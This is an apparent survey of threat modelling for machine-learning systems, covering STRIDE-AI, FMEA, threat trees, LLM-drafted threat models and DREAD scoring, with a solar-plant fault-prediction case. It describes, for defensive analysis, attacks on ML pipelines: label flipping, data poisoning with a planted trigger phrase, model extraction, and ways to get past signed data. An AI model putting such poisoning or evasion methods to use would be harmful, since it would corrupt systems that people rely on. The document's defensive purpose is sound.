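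The failure mode is a flipped label, caused by an intruder or a dishonest supplier. Training stops early, the filter makes nearly twice as many errors, and users find more spam in their inboxes. Somebody has changed the data improperly, so integrity is lost and the threat is tampering. Whether availability is also lost depends on what the provider counts as a useful filter. If the provider allows at most 50 errors in 1,000, the filter from pass 4 is not good enough, and denial of service is a second threat.

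The profile alone would have given the same two threats. By using FMEA, the analyst also learns how the damage happens, and so discovers that the rule for stopping training is part of the problem.

### Failure modes of the other assets

The table gives the failure modes that Mauri and Damiani list for the other data assets, with the threats they assign to each.

| Data asset | Function | Failure modes | Threats |
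|---|---|---|---|
| Requirements | Define the goals and the data needed to reach them | They are unclear, overlook side effects of rules that the law imposes, or underestimate leaks | Denial of service |
| Raw data | Provide the initial pool of information | They are too few or unrepresentative; a biased selection can spoil even a large set | Spoofing, information disclosure, denial of service, elevation of privilege |
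| Pre-processed data | Provide a data set fit for analysis | Engineers prepare the data before setting the test items apart, so information about the test leaks into training | Tampering, denial of service |
| Labelled data | Teach the model the right answers | Someone deletes enough items, adds enough false ones or flips enough labels | Spoofing, tampering |
| Augmented data | Make up for scarce data and prevent over-fitting | They are inconsistent with the original set, or badly chosen alterations reduce accuracy | Tampering, denial of service |
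| Held-out test cases | Check performance on inputs of special interest | Accuracy on them does not reflect the business goals, or careless selection triggers needless retraining | Tampering, information disclosure, denial of service |
| Inferences | Give results that people can act on | They have high entropy, meaning that they are too uncertain to be informative | Spoofing, tampering, denial of service, elevation of privilege |

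The threats in the last column often don't follow from the failure modes beside them. Both failure modes for raw data concern how well the data represent the world. They could make a model useless, which is a denial of service, but neither involves a leak or a stolen privilege. Similarly, an uncertain inference doesn't imply that someone forged it. The paper assigns properties to each asset without showing which failure mode leads to which property, so the analyst has to work that out.

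Deriving threats from the ways a few of the model and artefact assets can fail shows why the method is worth the effort. An artefact here is something like a hardware design or a description of the data's format. A learned index is a small model that predicts where a record sits in a database.

| Asset | Failure mode | Property violated | Threat | Is the property in the 2022 profile? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
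| Hyper-parameters | Someone alters them so that the model over-fits certain training data | Integrity | Tampering | No |
| Model parameters | They carry hidden information out through the inferences | Confidentiality | Information disclosure | Yes |
| Trained model | Live data differ too much from the training data | Availability | Denial of service | Yes |
| Deployed model | Someone doctors it to benefit a third party | Integrity | Tampering | Yes |
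| Hardware design | Physical measurements of the chip reveal the model's parameters | Confidentiality | Information disclosure | Yes |
| Learned index | It reveals how the data are distributed | Confidentiality | Information disclosure | No |

The assets and failure modes come from Mauri and Damiani, and the properties follow from applying their definitions to each failure. In the first and last rows, the failure list includes a danger that the ready-made profile omits.

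### Threat trees

To find out whether a threat such as tampering is possible in a given system, the expert in Mauri and Damiani's method asks the developers what conditions would allow it, then classifies it as atomic or composite. An atomic threat needs only one condition. For example, obtaining a copy of a nearest-neighbour model is enough to get its training data. A composite threat needs several conditions, which the expert draws as a threat tree (often called an attack tree), with the threat at the top and the conditions branching below it.

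For the flipped validation label, a simple tree has two branches, either of which is enough:

- An intruder changes the label in storage. He needs both of these:
  - permission to write to the validation set
  - a provider that does not notice changes to stored files
- A supplier's employee attaches the wrong label before delivery. He needs both of these:
  - a way of getting his message into the validation set rather than the training set
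  - a provider that does not check the supplier's labels

Each branch needs both of its conditions, so the provider can close a branch by removing either one, but it has to close both branches to stop the threat. If it digitally signs the validation set on arrival and checks the signature before each use, it will notice an intruder's changes, which closes the first branch. The second branch stays open because the label would already be false when the provider signed it.

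A tree makes the expert's reasoning easy to check, but readers can't tell a threat the expert overlooked from one that has been dealt with. If nobody thinks of an engineer who is authorised to edit the validation set, a signature and a check on suppliers will seem to be enough.

### Looking up threats from a diagram

An analyst who derives threats by hand has to revisit the analysis whenever the system changes. *Asset-centric Threat Modeling for AI-based Systems* (von der Assen, Sharif et al., 2024) criticises STRIDE-AI for this and presents ThreatFinderAI, a tool that automates much of the search.

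The user first names a key asset and the property that matters most for it, such as the confidentiality of customer data. They then draw the system in an ordinary diagram editor, using a library of 72 symbols for AI assets based on a report by ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency. Each symbol has a hidden label identifying the asset and its category, such as data, model or actor. When the drawing is finished, the program reads the labels and lists the assets.

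The program then looks these up in catalogues of threats from ENISA, MITRE ATLAS and the AI Exchange of OWASP, a non-profit security organisation. Von der Assen and colleagues have converted the catalogues into a common format that links each threat to a kind of asset and a stage of the pipeline. If the drawing contains training data, for example, the program can suggest poisoning as a threat. It highlights threats to the key asset or property, and the user can filter the rest by asset, stage or impact before deciding which ones apply. For a law firm's planned letter-writing system, von der Assen and colleagues used these filters to narrow the list of threats to customer information from six to three. The program finds possible controls in the same way, mainly by the stage at which a threat occurs.

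This saves the user from having to know the literature, but in ThreatFinderAI the property only helps to sort threats that somebody has already catalogued, whereas in STRIDE-AI the analyst derives threats from it. The program also works only from what the user has drawn. Von der Assen and colleagues therefore advise drawing the step where training data is collected, even when another company supplies the trained model, since poisoning could have happened at that step.

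### Threat models drafted by language models

Language models can read a description of a system and propose failures that fit it, so in principle they could do more than look up threats. Wäspi (2025), in *Design and Evaluation of a Large Language Model-powered Threat Modeling Approach*, took a cautious route when adding a language model to ThreatFinderAI. His prototype compares the text of OWASP's threat descriptions with the assets in a diagram and selects the closest matches. The language model runs only after this selection, to explain where in the system each threat could occur.

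To test the selection, Wäspi asked a security expert, an AI specialist, a software engineer and an economist to choose the most relevant threats for two fictional systems. With its best settings, the prototype listed only five threats for one system and seven for the other, and each list included the four threats that participants named most often for that system. But the best settings differed between the systems, and Wäspi identified them by checking against these same answers, so the prototype might do worse on a new system. The participants also did not agree very well. For one system, which predicts patients' health problems, they named nine threats between them, and only one was on all four lists.

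The quality of the explanations varied by model. The four interviewees gave Gemini 1.5 Flash an average score of 4.1 out of 5 and liked its references to particular parts of the diagram. The smallest model, a version of DeepSeek-R1, scored 2.1 and described a threat that did not apply.

A larger comparison, *A comparative benchmark study of LLM-based threat elicitation tools* (Mollaeefar, Raciti and colleagues, 2025), examined 56 threat models that six tools produced for two systems using biometric login. The threats somewhat resembled those written by people, but the tools performed poorly overall and were especially bad at finding the threats that experts had found. The wording of the prompts mattered about as much as the reasoning ability of the underlying model.

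The best result so far comes from comparing a tool's output with known flaws. In *Validating Threat Modeling Results with the Help of Vulnerable Test Applications*, Adamov, Fucci and colleagues (2026) tested their own tool, ThreMoLIA, on two deliberately vulnerable applications. ThreMoLIA, which ran on GPT-5, received diagrams and descriptions but not the list of flaws. It covered 65 of the 70 known vulnerabilities, while Microsoft's conventional threat-modelling tool covered 39. The difference was starkest for an AI customer-support feature in a banking application, where ThreMoLIA's best runs covered all ten vulnerabilities and Microsoft's tool covered none.

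The comparison somewhat overstates ThreMoLIA's performance. For the banking application, its best score of 58 out of 63 vulnerabilities combines two configurations with different prompts, which covered 54 and 52 separately. GPT-5's training data may also have included the applications, though Adamov and colleagues renamed them to reduce this risk. Even so, ThreMoLIA covered 46 of the 63 with only a data flow diagram, while Microsoft's tool covered 35. The more serious limitation is that the score does not count false alarms, so a tool that listed every conceivable threat would score very well.

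Irrelevant and empty threats are a problem for the people who have to read them. In their workshop slides *On the usefulness of LLM-generated threat descriptions*, Verreydt, Van Landuyt and colleagues give the example of a "threat" that was really advice to log every login attempt. They argue that a useful description identifies the design flaw and a remedy, explains why the threat matters, and fits the particular system. Many automatic measures would not detect a failure on these points. Grofsky (2025), for instance, matched 85.4% of the threats from his tool AegisShield to techniques in MITRE's general catalogue of attacks. A match shows that a threat is of a recognised kind, but the system under study may not be exposed to it.

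*ThreatForest* (2026) describes a program that uses language models to draft attack trees from a system's code. To guard against invented threats, the program ties each draft to evidence in the code, rejects any output that mentions a nonexistent component, and has a human expert mark false alarms. The same approach would suit FMEA. A language model could propose failure modes, and the asset's owner could strike out the impossible ones.

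Step four needs checking as well. *Threat Modelling using Domain-Adapted Language Models* (Pourhanifeh, AbdulGhaffar and Matrawy, 2026) tested how well eight language models, in 52 configurations, sorted threats to 5G networks into the STRIDE types. Larger models usually did better, but not consistently or well enough to be reliable. Newer models have since overtaken many of those in these studies, so the low scores are a poor guide to what the best models can do now. However good the draft is, each threat still has to be checked against the actual system.

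### Where the derivation breaks down

FMEA examines one asset at a time, so it can miss attacks that begin in one asset and take effect in another. Suppose a spammer sends thousands of harmless messages containing the phrase "violet umbrella", and users correctly report them as "not spam". The filter learns to treat the phrase as a sign of legitimate mail. Months later, the spammer puts the phrase in advertisements and they get through. The owners of the labelled data and the deployed filter can each miss the attack, because no labels were flipped and nobody altered the filter.

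The function network should help here, because it connects what the filter does to the data it learned from. But Mauri and Damiani do not draw one in their paper, and they deliberately do not study consequences when they list failure modes. An analyst who wants to catch such attacks has to follow each failure through the network to the deployed model.

STRIDE pairs each property with one threat but doesn't account for one threat making another easier. A spammer might query the filter until he can build a close copy of it, which breaches the confidentiality of its parameters. He can then privately test thousands of advertisements on the copy and send only those that pass. An analyst who considers the copying alone may dismiss it as a minor commercial problem.

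The seven data assets in the 2021 paper have 18 required properties in total, so there are 18 × 17 = 306 ordered pairs in which the loss of one property might cause the loss of another. Few teams would check them all. A threat tree can handle the important cases if the expert enters one threat as a condition of another. *SoK* (2026), a survey of colluding attackers in machine-learning pipelines, starts from the attacker instead and gives a single way to describe the attacker's characteristics in both separate and combined attacks.

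Mauri and Damiani intend failure modes to cover both flawed design and hostile acts, so some of the threats are accidental. For example, unclear requirements appear under denial of service, although the paper reports no direct attacks on requirements. Another accidental failure is an email filter that gets worse because people have started to write different emails. Such cases have no attacker for a threat tree to describe, and a digital signature will not help.

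Including accidents is useful because someone may cause the same failure on purpose. Mauri and Damiani mention companies that released biased data in the hope that competitors would train on it. It makes sense to keep both accidents and attacks in the list and record the cause of each, so that attacks go to the security team and accidents go to the data team.

An analyst can check every listed asset against six properties and still not know whether they have found everything that could go wrong with it. The automated tools have the same limitation. Von der Assen and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot prove the threats they found are complete. When Díaz Ferreyra and colleagues applied ThreatFinderAI and two other methods to a company's email-processing system, all three missed five of the nine relevant categories in OWASP's list of risks for language-model applications. The missed categories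 included supply-chain weaknesses and giving a model too much freedom to act.

Test applications with planted flaws, like those of Adamov and colleagues, are a partial remedy. They can show that a method misses some flaws, but a perfect score would show only that it finds the planted ones.

Mauri and Damiani accept that listing every failure at the first attempt is not feasible, so they say teams must keep updating the failure modes as they learn more about the system and as researchers discover new weaknesses. They see this as a collaborative effort, and Mauri has put the failure lists and mappings in a public repository.

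The 2022 tables need updating, as catalogues of attacks do, so they lose part of their advantage over those catalogues. But many updates will be small. If someone invents a new way of altering validation data, the analyst only has to add a branch to the tree for "tampering with validation data", which is already on the list. A new kind of asset requires a larger update. For example, the tables have no entry for the standing instructions that a company gives a language model.

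Mauri and Damiani do not say how often a team should update its lists. According to Wäspi, OWASP recommends creating a new threat model after a new feature, a security incident or a change in the system's architecture. A team whose filter retrains every night would also need to decide how large a change in the data should prompt one.

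## A worked case: fault prediction for solar power plants

Mauri and Damiani illustrate STRIDE-AI with a system that predicts equipment faults at solar power plants. The company behind it, which they call LIGHT (short for Light-source), is one of Europe's larger renewable-energy providers. LIGHT wants to repair equipment before it fails and interrupts the power supply.

The model runs on TOREADOR, a platform from an EU-funded research project. According to CORDIS, the European Commission's database of such projects, TOREADOR aimed to help companies that lacked the expertise or budget to analyse large datasets themselves. LIGHT therefore sends its data to an outside system and acts on the results, so the two sides need to authenticate each other.

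### From the sensors to the dashboard

Mauri and Damiani describe the route in eight steps.

1. Sensors at a power station send readings of power and other variables to a data logger, a card with a network connection. The logger has a root of trust, a protected component that other security functions, such as signing data, can rely on.
2. The logger forwards the data to a receiver inside LIGHT's own network.
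3. An anonymity agent prepares the data and removes the metadata. It leaves the metadata in training data, where they are only dummy values.
4. LIGHT streams the prepared data to TOREADOR.
5. TOREADOR stores the data and feeds them to a model, either to train and validate it or to predict faults.
6. In production, TOREADOR returns the predictions to LIGHT. During training it returns nothing.
7. LIGHT's employees log in to a dashboard and examine the predictions.
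8. LIGHT acts on them, for example by servicing a component early.

The eight steps leave out the labelling of the training data. A label here might record whether the equipment failed within a week of a reading. Mauri and Damiani mention only in their discussion of threats that LIGHT adds the labels before it streams the training set to TOREADOR. The most interesting vulnerability in the case arises at the labelling stage, so an analyst who worked only from the eight steps could easily miss it.

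*Modeling Threats to AI-ML Systems Using STRIDE*, the 2022 version, describes the data in more detail. Mauri and Damiani consider a single monitoring device, a G59 relay, which disconnects a plant if the grid's voltage or frequency goes out of range. The relay supplies energy, power, voltage, current and frequency data, along with alarms. A production table records the plant's hourly output. The metadata include the plant's GPS location, the dates it was active and its owner, who may be a private individual.

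### The nine assets

The table lists the nine assets from the 2021 paper. A stream is data that arrives continuously, and a batch is a stored set of data that a program processes together.

| Asset in 2021 | Required properties | Threats | In the 2022 list |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Excess raw data | Authenticity, integrity | Spoofing, tampering | Same profile (1a) |
| 2. Raw data (stream) | Authenticity, integrity | Spoofing, tampering | Same profile (2a) |
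| 3. Raw data (batch) | Authenticity, integrity, authorization | Spoofing, tampering, elevation of privilege | Same profile (3a) |
| 4. Training data (stream) | Authenticity, integrity | Spoofing, tampering | Same profile (4a) |
| 5. Training and validation data (stream) | Authenticity, integrity, non-repudiation, authorization | Spoofing, tampering, repudiation, elevation of privilege | Same profile (5a) |
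| 6. Input data (stream) | Authenticity, integrity, non-repudiation | Spoofing, tampering, repudiation | Same profile (6a) |
| 7. Model parameters and hyper-parameters | Integrity, non-repudiation | Tampering, repudiation | Absent |
| 8. Inferences (stream) | Authenticity, integrity, non-repudiation, availability | Spoofing, tampering, repudiation, denial of service | Same profile (7a) |
| 9. Inferences (batch) | Authenticity, integrity, availability, authorization | Spoofing, tampering, denial of service, elevation of privilege | Same profile (8a) |

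Every asset needs integrity, and all but the parameters need authenticity. No asset needs confidentiality, which is odd in a system that has an anonymity agent. Mauri and Damiani's ready-made profile for raw data includes confidentiality, and they don't explain why LIGHT's raw data doesn't need it. LIGHT also took part in a second EU project, THREAT-ARREST, which developed security training. Cyberwatching.eu, a website about European security projects, lists privacy controls and the anonymity of energy data among the requirements of the project's smart-energy pilot.

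The omission matters because the anonymity agent might not anonymise the data well enough. Suppose LIGHT required that nobody at TOREADOR could tell which plant a record came from. Removing the GPS coordinates would not be enough if the records kept their times. The sun takes four minutes to cross one degree of longitude, so if the middle of one plant's generating day comes four minutes later than another's, the first plant is about one degree further west. The length of the generating day gives a rough latitude for most of the year. With frequent readings over many days, somebody could narrow down a plant's location from the times and the power output. An analyst working from the table has no reason to look for this problem, because information disclosure never appears in the threats column.

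Availability is listed only for the inferences. But if an attacker cuts the connection to the loggers, the model receives no data and the predictions stop. The analyst can still find this threat by asking what the inferences depend on, as FMEA requires, but not from the entry for input data, which omits availability.

Non-repudiation makes sense for data that pass between two organisations. If TOREADOR predicts that an inverter is sound and it burns out the next day, LIGHT may want proof of the prediction. The training data stream also passes between the two organisations, but its profile doesn't include non-repudiation. If somebody sends a corrupted training set, LIGHT and TOREADOR could each blame the other.

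In 2022 Mauri and Damiani divided the assets into data, numbered with an "a", and models, numbered with a "b". The list no longer included the combined entry for parameters and hyper-parameters. The general tables in the same paper give both of these assets confidentiality, availability and authorization, whereas the 2021 case gave them integrity and non-repudiation. The earlier profile would lead an analyst to worry about someone altering the parameters and the later one about someone stealing them, but LIGHT has reason to worry about both.

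### Spoofing the training data stream

Mauri and Damiani (2021) follow only one asset, the training data stream, through all the steps. Since the stream consists of labelled data, their security expert looks up the profile for that category, which lists authenticity and integrity. The corresponding threats are spoofing and tampering. The expert then asks the developers what would have to be true for each threat to occur.

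Spoofing here means posing as LIGHT to TOREADOR, or as TOREADOR to LIGHT. The conditions form a tree:

- The attacker poses as LIGHT. Either of these is enough:
  - the connection between the platforms has no authentication
  - he has stolen credentials that LIGHT uses to enter TOREADOR
- The attacker poses as TOREADOR. Either of these is enough:
  - the connection has no authentication
  - he has stolen credentials that TOREADOR uses to enter LIGHT

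An attacker who wants to sit unnoticed between the platforms has to do both. But TOREADOR returns no predictions during training, so an attacker who only wants to corrupt the training set just has to do the first. He can pose as LIGHT and send false data without having to send anything back.

Posing as TOREADOR, by contrast, gives an attacker LIGHT's training data. This is a leak, and the expert finds it here only because it happens to share a branch with spoofing. An attacker who copied the data by listening to an unencrypted connection would not have to pose as anyone, and neither branch would cover that attack.

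TOREADOR supports two-factor authentication, which requires something besides a password, such as a code from a phone. Mauri and Damiani point out that an attacker may find it easier to crack a password or obtain it with a phishing email if LIGHT's users have only a username and password. This is useful, but it applies to almost any system with a login, and they themselves call the spoofing tree a standard failure mode of distributed platforms.

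### Signed readings and unsigned labels

The tampering tree is more specific to machine learning. It has two main branches, either of which is enough:

- The attacker injects records that did not come from LIGHT, with random labels or labels of his choice.
- The attacker modifies records that did come from LIGHT by flipping their labels.

The loggers sign their data, so Mauri and Damiani delete the first branch and keep the second. Suppose a logger records that a plant was producing 480 kilowatts at 50.0 hertz at noon. It then uses a secret key to compute a signature from these figures, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the logger signed exactly these figures. An intruder who invents a record can't produce a valid signature for it, so TOREADOR can reject the record.

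LIGHT then adds the label "fault within a week". The signature covers the 480 kilowatts and the 50.0 hertz but not the label, which didn't exist when the logger signed. If an intruder changes the label to "no fault", the record still passes the signature check.

Flipping labels can do a lot of damage in this kind of system because faults are rare. Suppose 200 of 10,000 training records come from the week before a fault. An attacker who flips 100 of those 200 labels changes only 1% of the training set but removes half of the examples that could teach the model to recognize an approaching fault. The company may not notice from the model's overall accuracy, since a model that never predicts a fault would still classify 98% of the original records correctly.

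Mauri and Damiani's reasoning about the order of signing and labelling is sound, and it is the best part of the case. They recognise that signing the data does not rule out all tampering. But they delete the injection branch a little too readily, because a signature on the readings blocks injection only under certain conditions.

Signatures help only if someone checks them, and Mauri and Damiani don't say whether TOREADOR does. The anonymity agent also has to leave the signed records unchanged, because any change invalidates the signature. Leaving the metadata in the training records helps, but the agent also prepares the data in other ways. If it rounds or rescales the readings, TOREADOR can no longer check them against the logger's signature.

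An attacker may also be able to inject records without forging anything. He could copy one genuine record a thousand times and give every copy a false label. Each signature would be valid, so TOREADOR would also need to reject duplicates. He could also interfere with a sensor, since the logger signs whatever the sensor reports. Power stations are often remote, and someone who reaches the equipment may be able to extract the logger's key. The injection branch should therefore stay in the tree, with these conditions beneath it, until LIGHT has ruled them out.

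The two trees are also connected. Mauri and Damiani note that spoofing may result in tampering, as when an attacker with LIGHT's password sends TOREADOR genuine readings with altered labels. Two-factor authentication would make this harder, but it would not stop an employee from flipping labels inside LIGHT before the data leave. If LIGHT authorised him to label the data, STRIDE-AI's definition of integrity does not cover his changes, just as it did not cover those of the spam filter's bribed labeller.

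### The trained model and the slow processor

In 2022 Mauri and Damiani also examined the trained model, asset 3b, which needs integrity and availability. The corresponding threats are tampering and denial of service. For tampering, they imagine an attacker who can interfere with the model while it runs on the remote platform and forces it to use the CPU instead of the faster GPU. They suppose, without reporting a measurement, that each prediction then takes twice as long, so the results are out of date when they arrive.

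Doubling the processing time creates a growing backlog only if the model was already busy for more than half the time. Suppose a new set of readings arrives every hour. If the model takes 5 minutes to process a set on the GPU, it takes 10 on the CPU, which would hardly affect LIGHT. If it takes 40 minutes on the GPU, it takes 80 on the CPU, and the model can't finish one set before the next arrives. Each prediction is then delayed 20 minutes more than the one before. The first comes 80 minutes after its readings arrive, and the one for readings a day later comes 560 minutes after they arrive, or more than nine hours.

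Classifying this attack as tampering is strange, since it affects availability. The likely reason is that the attacker changes the settings that determine where the model runs. STRIDE-AI's definition of integrity covers any information used during a model's life, so it could include these settings. But the settings are a separate asset from the trained model. The model's parameters are unchanged, and its predictions should be practically the same, but they no longer arrive on time.

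STRIDE-AI's definition of availability doesn't include a deadline, which may have contributed to the confusion. Mauri and Damiani include denial of service among the threats to the trained model, but their tree is for tampering, and they don't score denial of service when they rate the threats.

The choice of category affects what LIGHT would do next. An engineer who reads "tampering with the trained model" will probably compare the model file with a trusted copy, find that they match and conclude that nothing is wrong. One who reads "denial of service" is more likely to measure how old the predictions are when they reach the dashboard. The analyst would do better to record that tampering with the platform's settings leads to denial of service against the predictions.

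Classifying the attack by its effect also covers attackers who don't change any settings. The term "energy-latency attack", which Mauri and Damiani use for their example, comes from research on inputs designed to slow a model down. Someone who could feed such inputs to LIGHT's model would cause the same delay without access to the platform. Mauri and Damiani's general list of attacks on trained models includes a much clearer case of tampering, where the attacker replaces the model file with a poisoned one. They consider this more likely when the model runs in the cloud, so LIGHT, whose model runs on somebody else's platform, should take it seriously.

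### How much the case proves

The case shows that STRIDE-AI can lead from a general list of properties to a specific weakness in a real architecture, here the gap between signing and labelling, which LIGHT's engineers could fix. TOREADOR also deployed the system as a pilot. CORDIS's *Periodic Reporting for period 2*, which covers the project's work up to the end of 2018, lists the analysis of energy production among four pilots. This pilot and one other ran on the shared platform, while the remaining two ran on their owners' premises for privacy reasons.

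But the case uses only part of the method. The expert takes the profiles of the training data and the trained model from the ready-made tables. Mauri and Damiani do not show LIGHT's asset owners listing functions, or an action manager working out how each function could fail. FMEA is meant to find failures that the tables omit, but the case gives no evidence of how well it does this.

They also don't compare STRIDE-AI with another method. A rough comparison on paper for the training data stream doesn't favour STRIDE-AI. An analyst using Microsoft's standard threats for data flows and processes would have found both threats in STRIDE-AI's profile, as well as the possible leak of training data that the profile leaves out. The analyst would also have had more entries to consider, many of them probably unimportant. Neither approach by itself would have revealed the problem with the labels, because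 the analyst also had to know that attackers flip labels and learn from the developers when LIGHT adds the labels.

Mauri and Damiani carried out the validation themselves. They describe what "the security expert" does but don't report that any independent expert tried the method, so the case can't show whether a security team without their knowledge of machine learning would have noticed the gap. They also don't count the threats that the analysis missed, which would be hard without a second analysis or a record of later incidents. Evidence of how well such methods work for practitioners has to come from other studies.

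No one deployed a control and tested it, either. In *AegisShield*, Grofsky lists the lack of a comprehensive framework of controls as the gap in the 2022 paper. Mauri and Damiani had already acknowledged in 2021 that selecting controls was outside their paper's scope. The case therefore ends with weaknesses that LIGHT ought to fix and no report of whether it did.

The two EU projects do little to fill these gaps. TOREADOR's final reporting period ended more than two years before Mauri and Damiani presented STRIDE-AI. CORDIS lists reports on implementing and validating the platform for the energy pilot, but these concern energy data analysis. The project's publication list contains nothing on STRIDE-AI.

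THREAT-ARREST was more likely to lead to a follow-up, because its goals included securing applications like LIGHT's. Its *Periodic Reporting for period 2* covers work up to the end of August 2021, about a month after the conference at which Mauri and Damiani presented the method. The project's main result was a prototype platform for security training, according to CORDIS's *Simulation training platform for enhanced cybersecurity*. It is unclear whether anyone in the project used the analysis of LIGHT's system afterwards. The 2022 paper, published a year after that period ended, extends the analysis to the trained model but reports no trial at LIGHT. Mauri and Damiani's public repository has an entry for the LIGHT case and a note that more material will follow "shortly".

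## Ranking the threats

The table of LIGHT's nine assets lists 26 threats, and a complete analysis would produce more. LIGHT can't address them all at once, so somebody has to decide which to address first.

### DREAD and the solar plant

Mauri and Damiani rank threats with DREAD, a scoring scheme that Microsoft designed to complement STRIDE. The analyst rates each threat from 1 to 10 on five points and takes the mean:

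- **Damage:** how much harm the attack would do
- **Reproducibility:** how reliably an attacker could repeat it
- **Exploitability:** how easy it is to carry out
- **Affected users:** how many people it would harm
- **Discoverability:** how easily an attacker could find the weakness

They score the two threats to LIGHT's training data stream.

| Threat | Damage | Reproducibility | Exploitability | Affected users | Discoverability | Total | Mean |
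|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spoofing | 5 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 7 | 20 | 4.0 |
| Tampering | 7 | 2 | 6 | 2 | 5 | 22 | 4.4 |

Both threats count as medium risks, and tampering ranks higher. But their totals differ by only two points, so a three-point change in one rating can reverse the order.

Such a change would be easy to justify, because the skill needed for spoofing depends on the branch of the threat tree. If the 4 for exploitability is a compromise between the branches, an analyst who considered only the stolen-password branch might give a 7 instead. Spoofing would then total 23 and rank first.

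The damage ratings are also hard to reconcile. Spoofing gets a 5 and tampering a 7, but spoofing can lead to tampering, so its worst result is at least as bad. Raising the 5 to a 7 makes the two threats equal. One could defend the 5 by arguing that spoofing doesn't always lead to tampering, but then the rating partly measures likelihood, which other ratings already cover.

Small disagreements between analysts can change the ranking when the totals are this close. Suppose a second analyst rates both threats, and each of her ten ratings is equally likely to be one point lower than the published one, the same, or one point higher. If these differences are independent, she will rank spoofing first about 17% of the time and give the threats equal totals about 11% of the time.

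Averaging the scores can also hide a potentially disastrous threat. A threat that scores 10 for damage and 1 for everything else averages 2.8, so it ranks below a threat that scores 3 for everything.

### How far experts agree

Mauri and Damiani acknowledge that DREAD can give inconsistent results because the ratings are subjective. They say it is no longer recommended for use on its own, though people still use it for quick preliminary assessments. As evidence of the inconsistency, they cite *On inter-Rater reliability of information security experts*, in which Shoufan and Damiani (2017) measured agreement among security experts.

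Shoufan and Damiani asked 20 experts to assess 45 scenarios in which a drone exchanges control signals and other data with the ground. They measured agreement with Fleiss' kappa, which is 0% when raters agree only as often as expected by chance and 100% when they agree completely. Kappa ranged from 13.8% to 20.1%. If the experts had chosen among three levels and used each equally often, these values would mean that two experts agreed on 43% to 47% of their ratings, compared with 33% by chance.

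The experts agreed more on scenarios that most of them thought needed tight security. Fourteen of the 20 experts were biased towards a particular rating, and the other six agreed more with each other. Very small panels were less reliable, but adding experts beyond ten did not improve reliability. Shoufan and Damiani suggest testing a panel on toy problems first to find a subset of experts who agree. This would make the scores more consistent, but the chosen experts could still all make the same mistake.

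The study did not test DREAD, however. The experts judged each scenario's security needs in terms of confidentiality, integrity and availability. This is very close to drawing up a property profile, so the result is at least as worrying for the first half of STRIDE-AI as for the ranking. Two analysts who disagree about whether the training data need confidentiality will list different threats before they score any.

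Defining the scales more carefully might help. Shostack complained in 2008 that DREAD seemed to add up numbers "without defining their scales", which could make a judgement look like a calculation. *DREAD Threat Modeling*, a textbook chapter, defines an affected-users rating of 6 as a few users and 10 as all of them. Mauri and Damiani give both threats a 2 for affected users without explaining why, although a poisoned model could mislead everyone who relies on LIGHT's predictions. If both ratings were 10, the threats' mean scores would rise to 5.6 and 6.0. Their order would stay the same, but they would look considerably more serious.

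The chapter's discoverability scale is less useful for machine learning. A score of 5 means that web requests can reveal the weakness, and a 10 means that it is visible in a browser's address bar or a form. Neither definition helps an analyst rate how easily an attacker could discover that labels are unsigned.

Defined scales do not guarantee agreement either. Allodi (2020) reports that, in experiments, students' and security professionals' assessments of software vulnerabilities could vary a great deal even when they used CVSS, a widely used standard with written definitions.

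### Bug bars

Microsoft eventually replaced DREAD with a bug bar, a table that assigns a severity to each kind of flaw in advance. According to *The DREAD Pirates* on the Shostack + Friends Blog, it did so because raters were inconsistent, especially in the middle of the scale, and teams set an arbitrary cut-off, such as fixing everything above 6.5. Scores could also change suddenly. If somebody published a flaw, its discoverability could go from 1 to 10, adding 1.8 to the mean and raising a score of 5.5 to 7.3. Microsoft therefore needed a second system for flaws that outsiders reported, and the two systems repeatedly disagreed.

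Microsoft's *Prioritize security issues* describes five levels: critical, important, moderate, low and information. It says that each organisation should follow its own bug bar. For AI, Mauri and Damiani cite a supplement to Microsoft's bug bar by Marshall, Parikh and colleagues (2019), which describes nine kinds of attack but gives no severities. Marshall and colleagues give the severities in threat-modelling guidance published the same month. Some of these severities differ from those in Microsoft's current classification.

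| Attack | 2019 guidance | Current classification |
|---|---|---|
| Poisoning to cause particular errors | Critical | Critical if the model's decisions or content reach other users, low if they reach only the attacker |
| Poisoning to ruin the data generally | Important | The same as above |
| Evasion that produces a label the attacker chose | Critical | Critical or important if it exposes another user's data or lets the attacker act with that user's privileges; otherwise a content issue, assessed separately |
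| Membership inference | A privacy matter with no security rating | Moderate for confidential training data, low for other data |

Under the current classification, both of LIGHT's threats would probably be critical, because each can poison a model whose predictions other people use. Both were medium risks under DREAD. The bug bar doesn't determine which to fix first, but it shows that neither fix should be delayed.

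However, poisoning qualifies only if it has a demonstrable effect on the final model, according to Microsoft's *Updating our Vulnerability Severity Classification for AI Systems* (2023). LIGHT could test this by flipping some labels in a copy of its training set, retraining the model and counting the faults it misses. A team that is still designing its system may have no model to test, and would then have to assume that the attack works or use evidence from a similar system.

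A company can't copy Microsoft's bar unchanged. A misspelled advertisement that gets past a spam filter doesn't expose anyone's data, so the current classification would seem to treat it as only a content issue. But a mail provider runs the filter to stop such messages, so it should write its own row for evasion, perhaps rating it critical if one trick works on more than a certain share of messages.

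Mauri and Damiani caution that bug bars are not always easy to explain to people without security expertise. This is a weak reason for preferring DREAD, since "Critical, because it affects other users" is easier to explain than a 6 for exploitability.

Neither scheme accounts for the cost of a fix, as Shostack + Friends Blog points out. LIGHT could probably deal with stolen passwords quickly with two-factor authentication, whereas protecting the labels would take new software. Starting with the passwords would be sensible, even though tampering has the higher DREAD score.

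### Severity from the failure analysis

STRIDE-AI can also use the failure analysis to correct the ranking. The people who list an asset's failure modes may score the severity of each, and the analyst can treat that score as the minimum severity for any threat that causes the failure. This stops the analyst from giving a low score to a threat whose consequences the asset's owner considers grave.

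Suppose LIGHT's engineers give "the labels are wrong" a severity of 8 out of 10, because a missed fault can destroy an inverter. If that severity is a lower bound on the DREAD mean, spoofing and tampering both rise to 8. If it is a lower bound only on the damage rating, both average 4.6. Either way, the two threats now rank equally because both can cause the same failure.

The second version is better. Severity describes what happens if the labels are wrong, and a nearly impossible attack shouldn't get a mean of 8 for severity alone. With the bound on damage, the other four ratings still affect the mean.

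### Likelihood times impact

The 2026 framework uses a simpler formula. Tsafac Nkombong and Schwarz rate likelihood and impact from 1 to 5 and multiply them. A likelihood of 1 means the attack needs significant resources and has no public tools, while 5 means automated tools make it possible with very little expertise. Impact runs from a negligible loss of quality to a catastrophe such as a leak of personal data. Scores of 20 or more are critical, 12 to 19 high, 6 to 11 medium, and 5 or less low.

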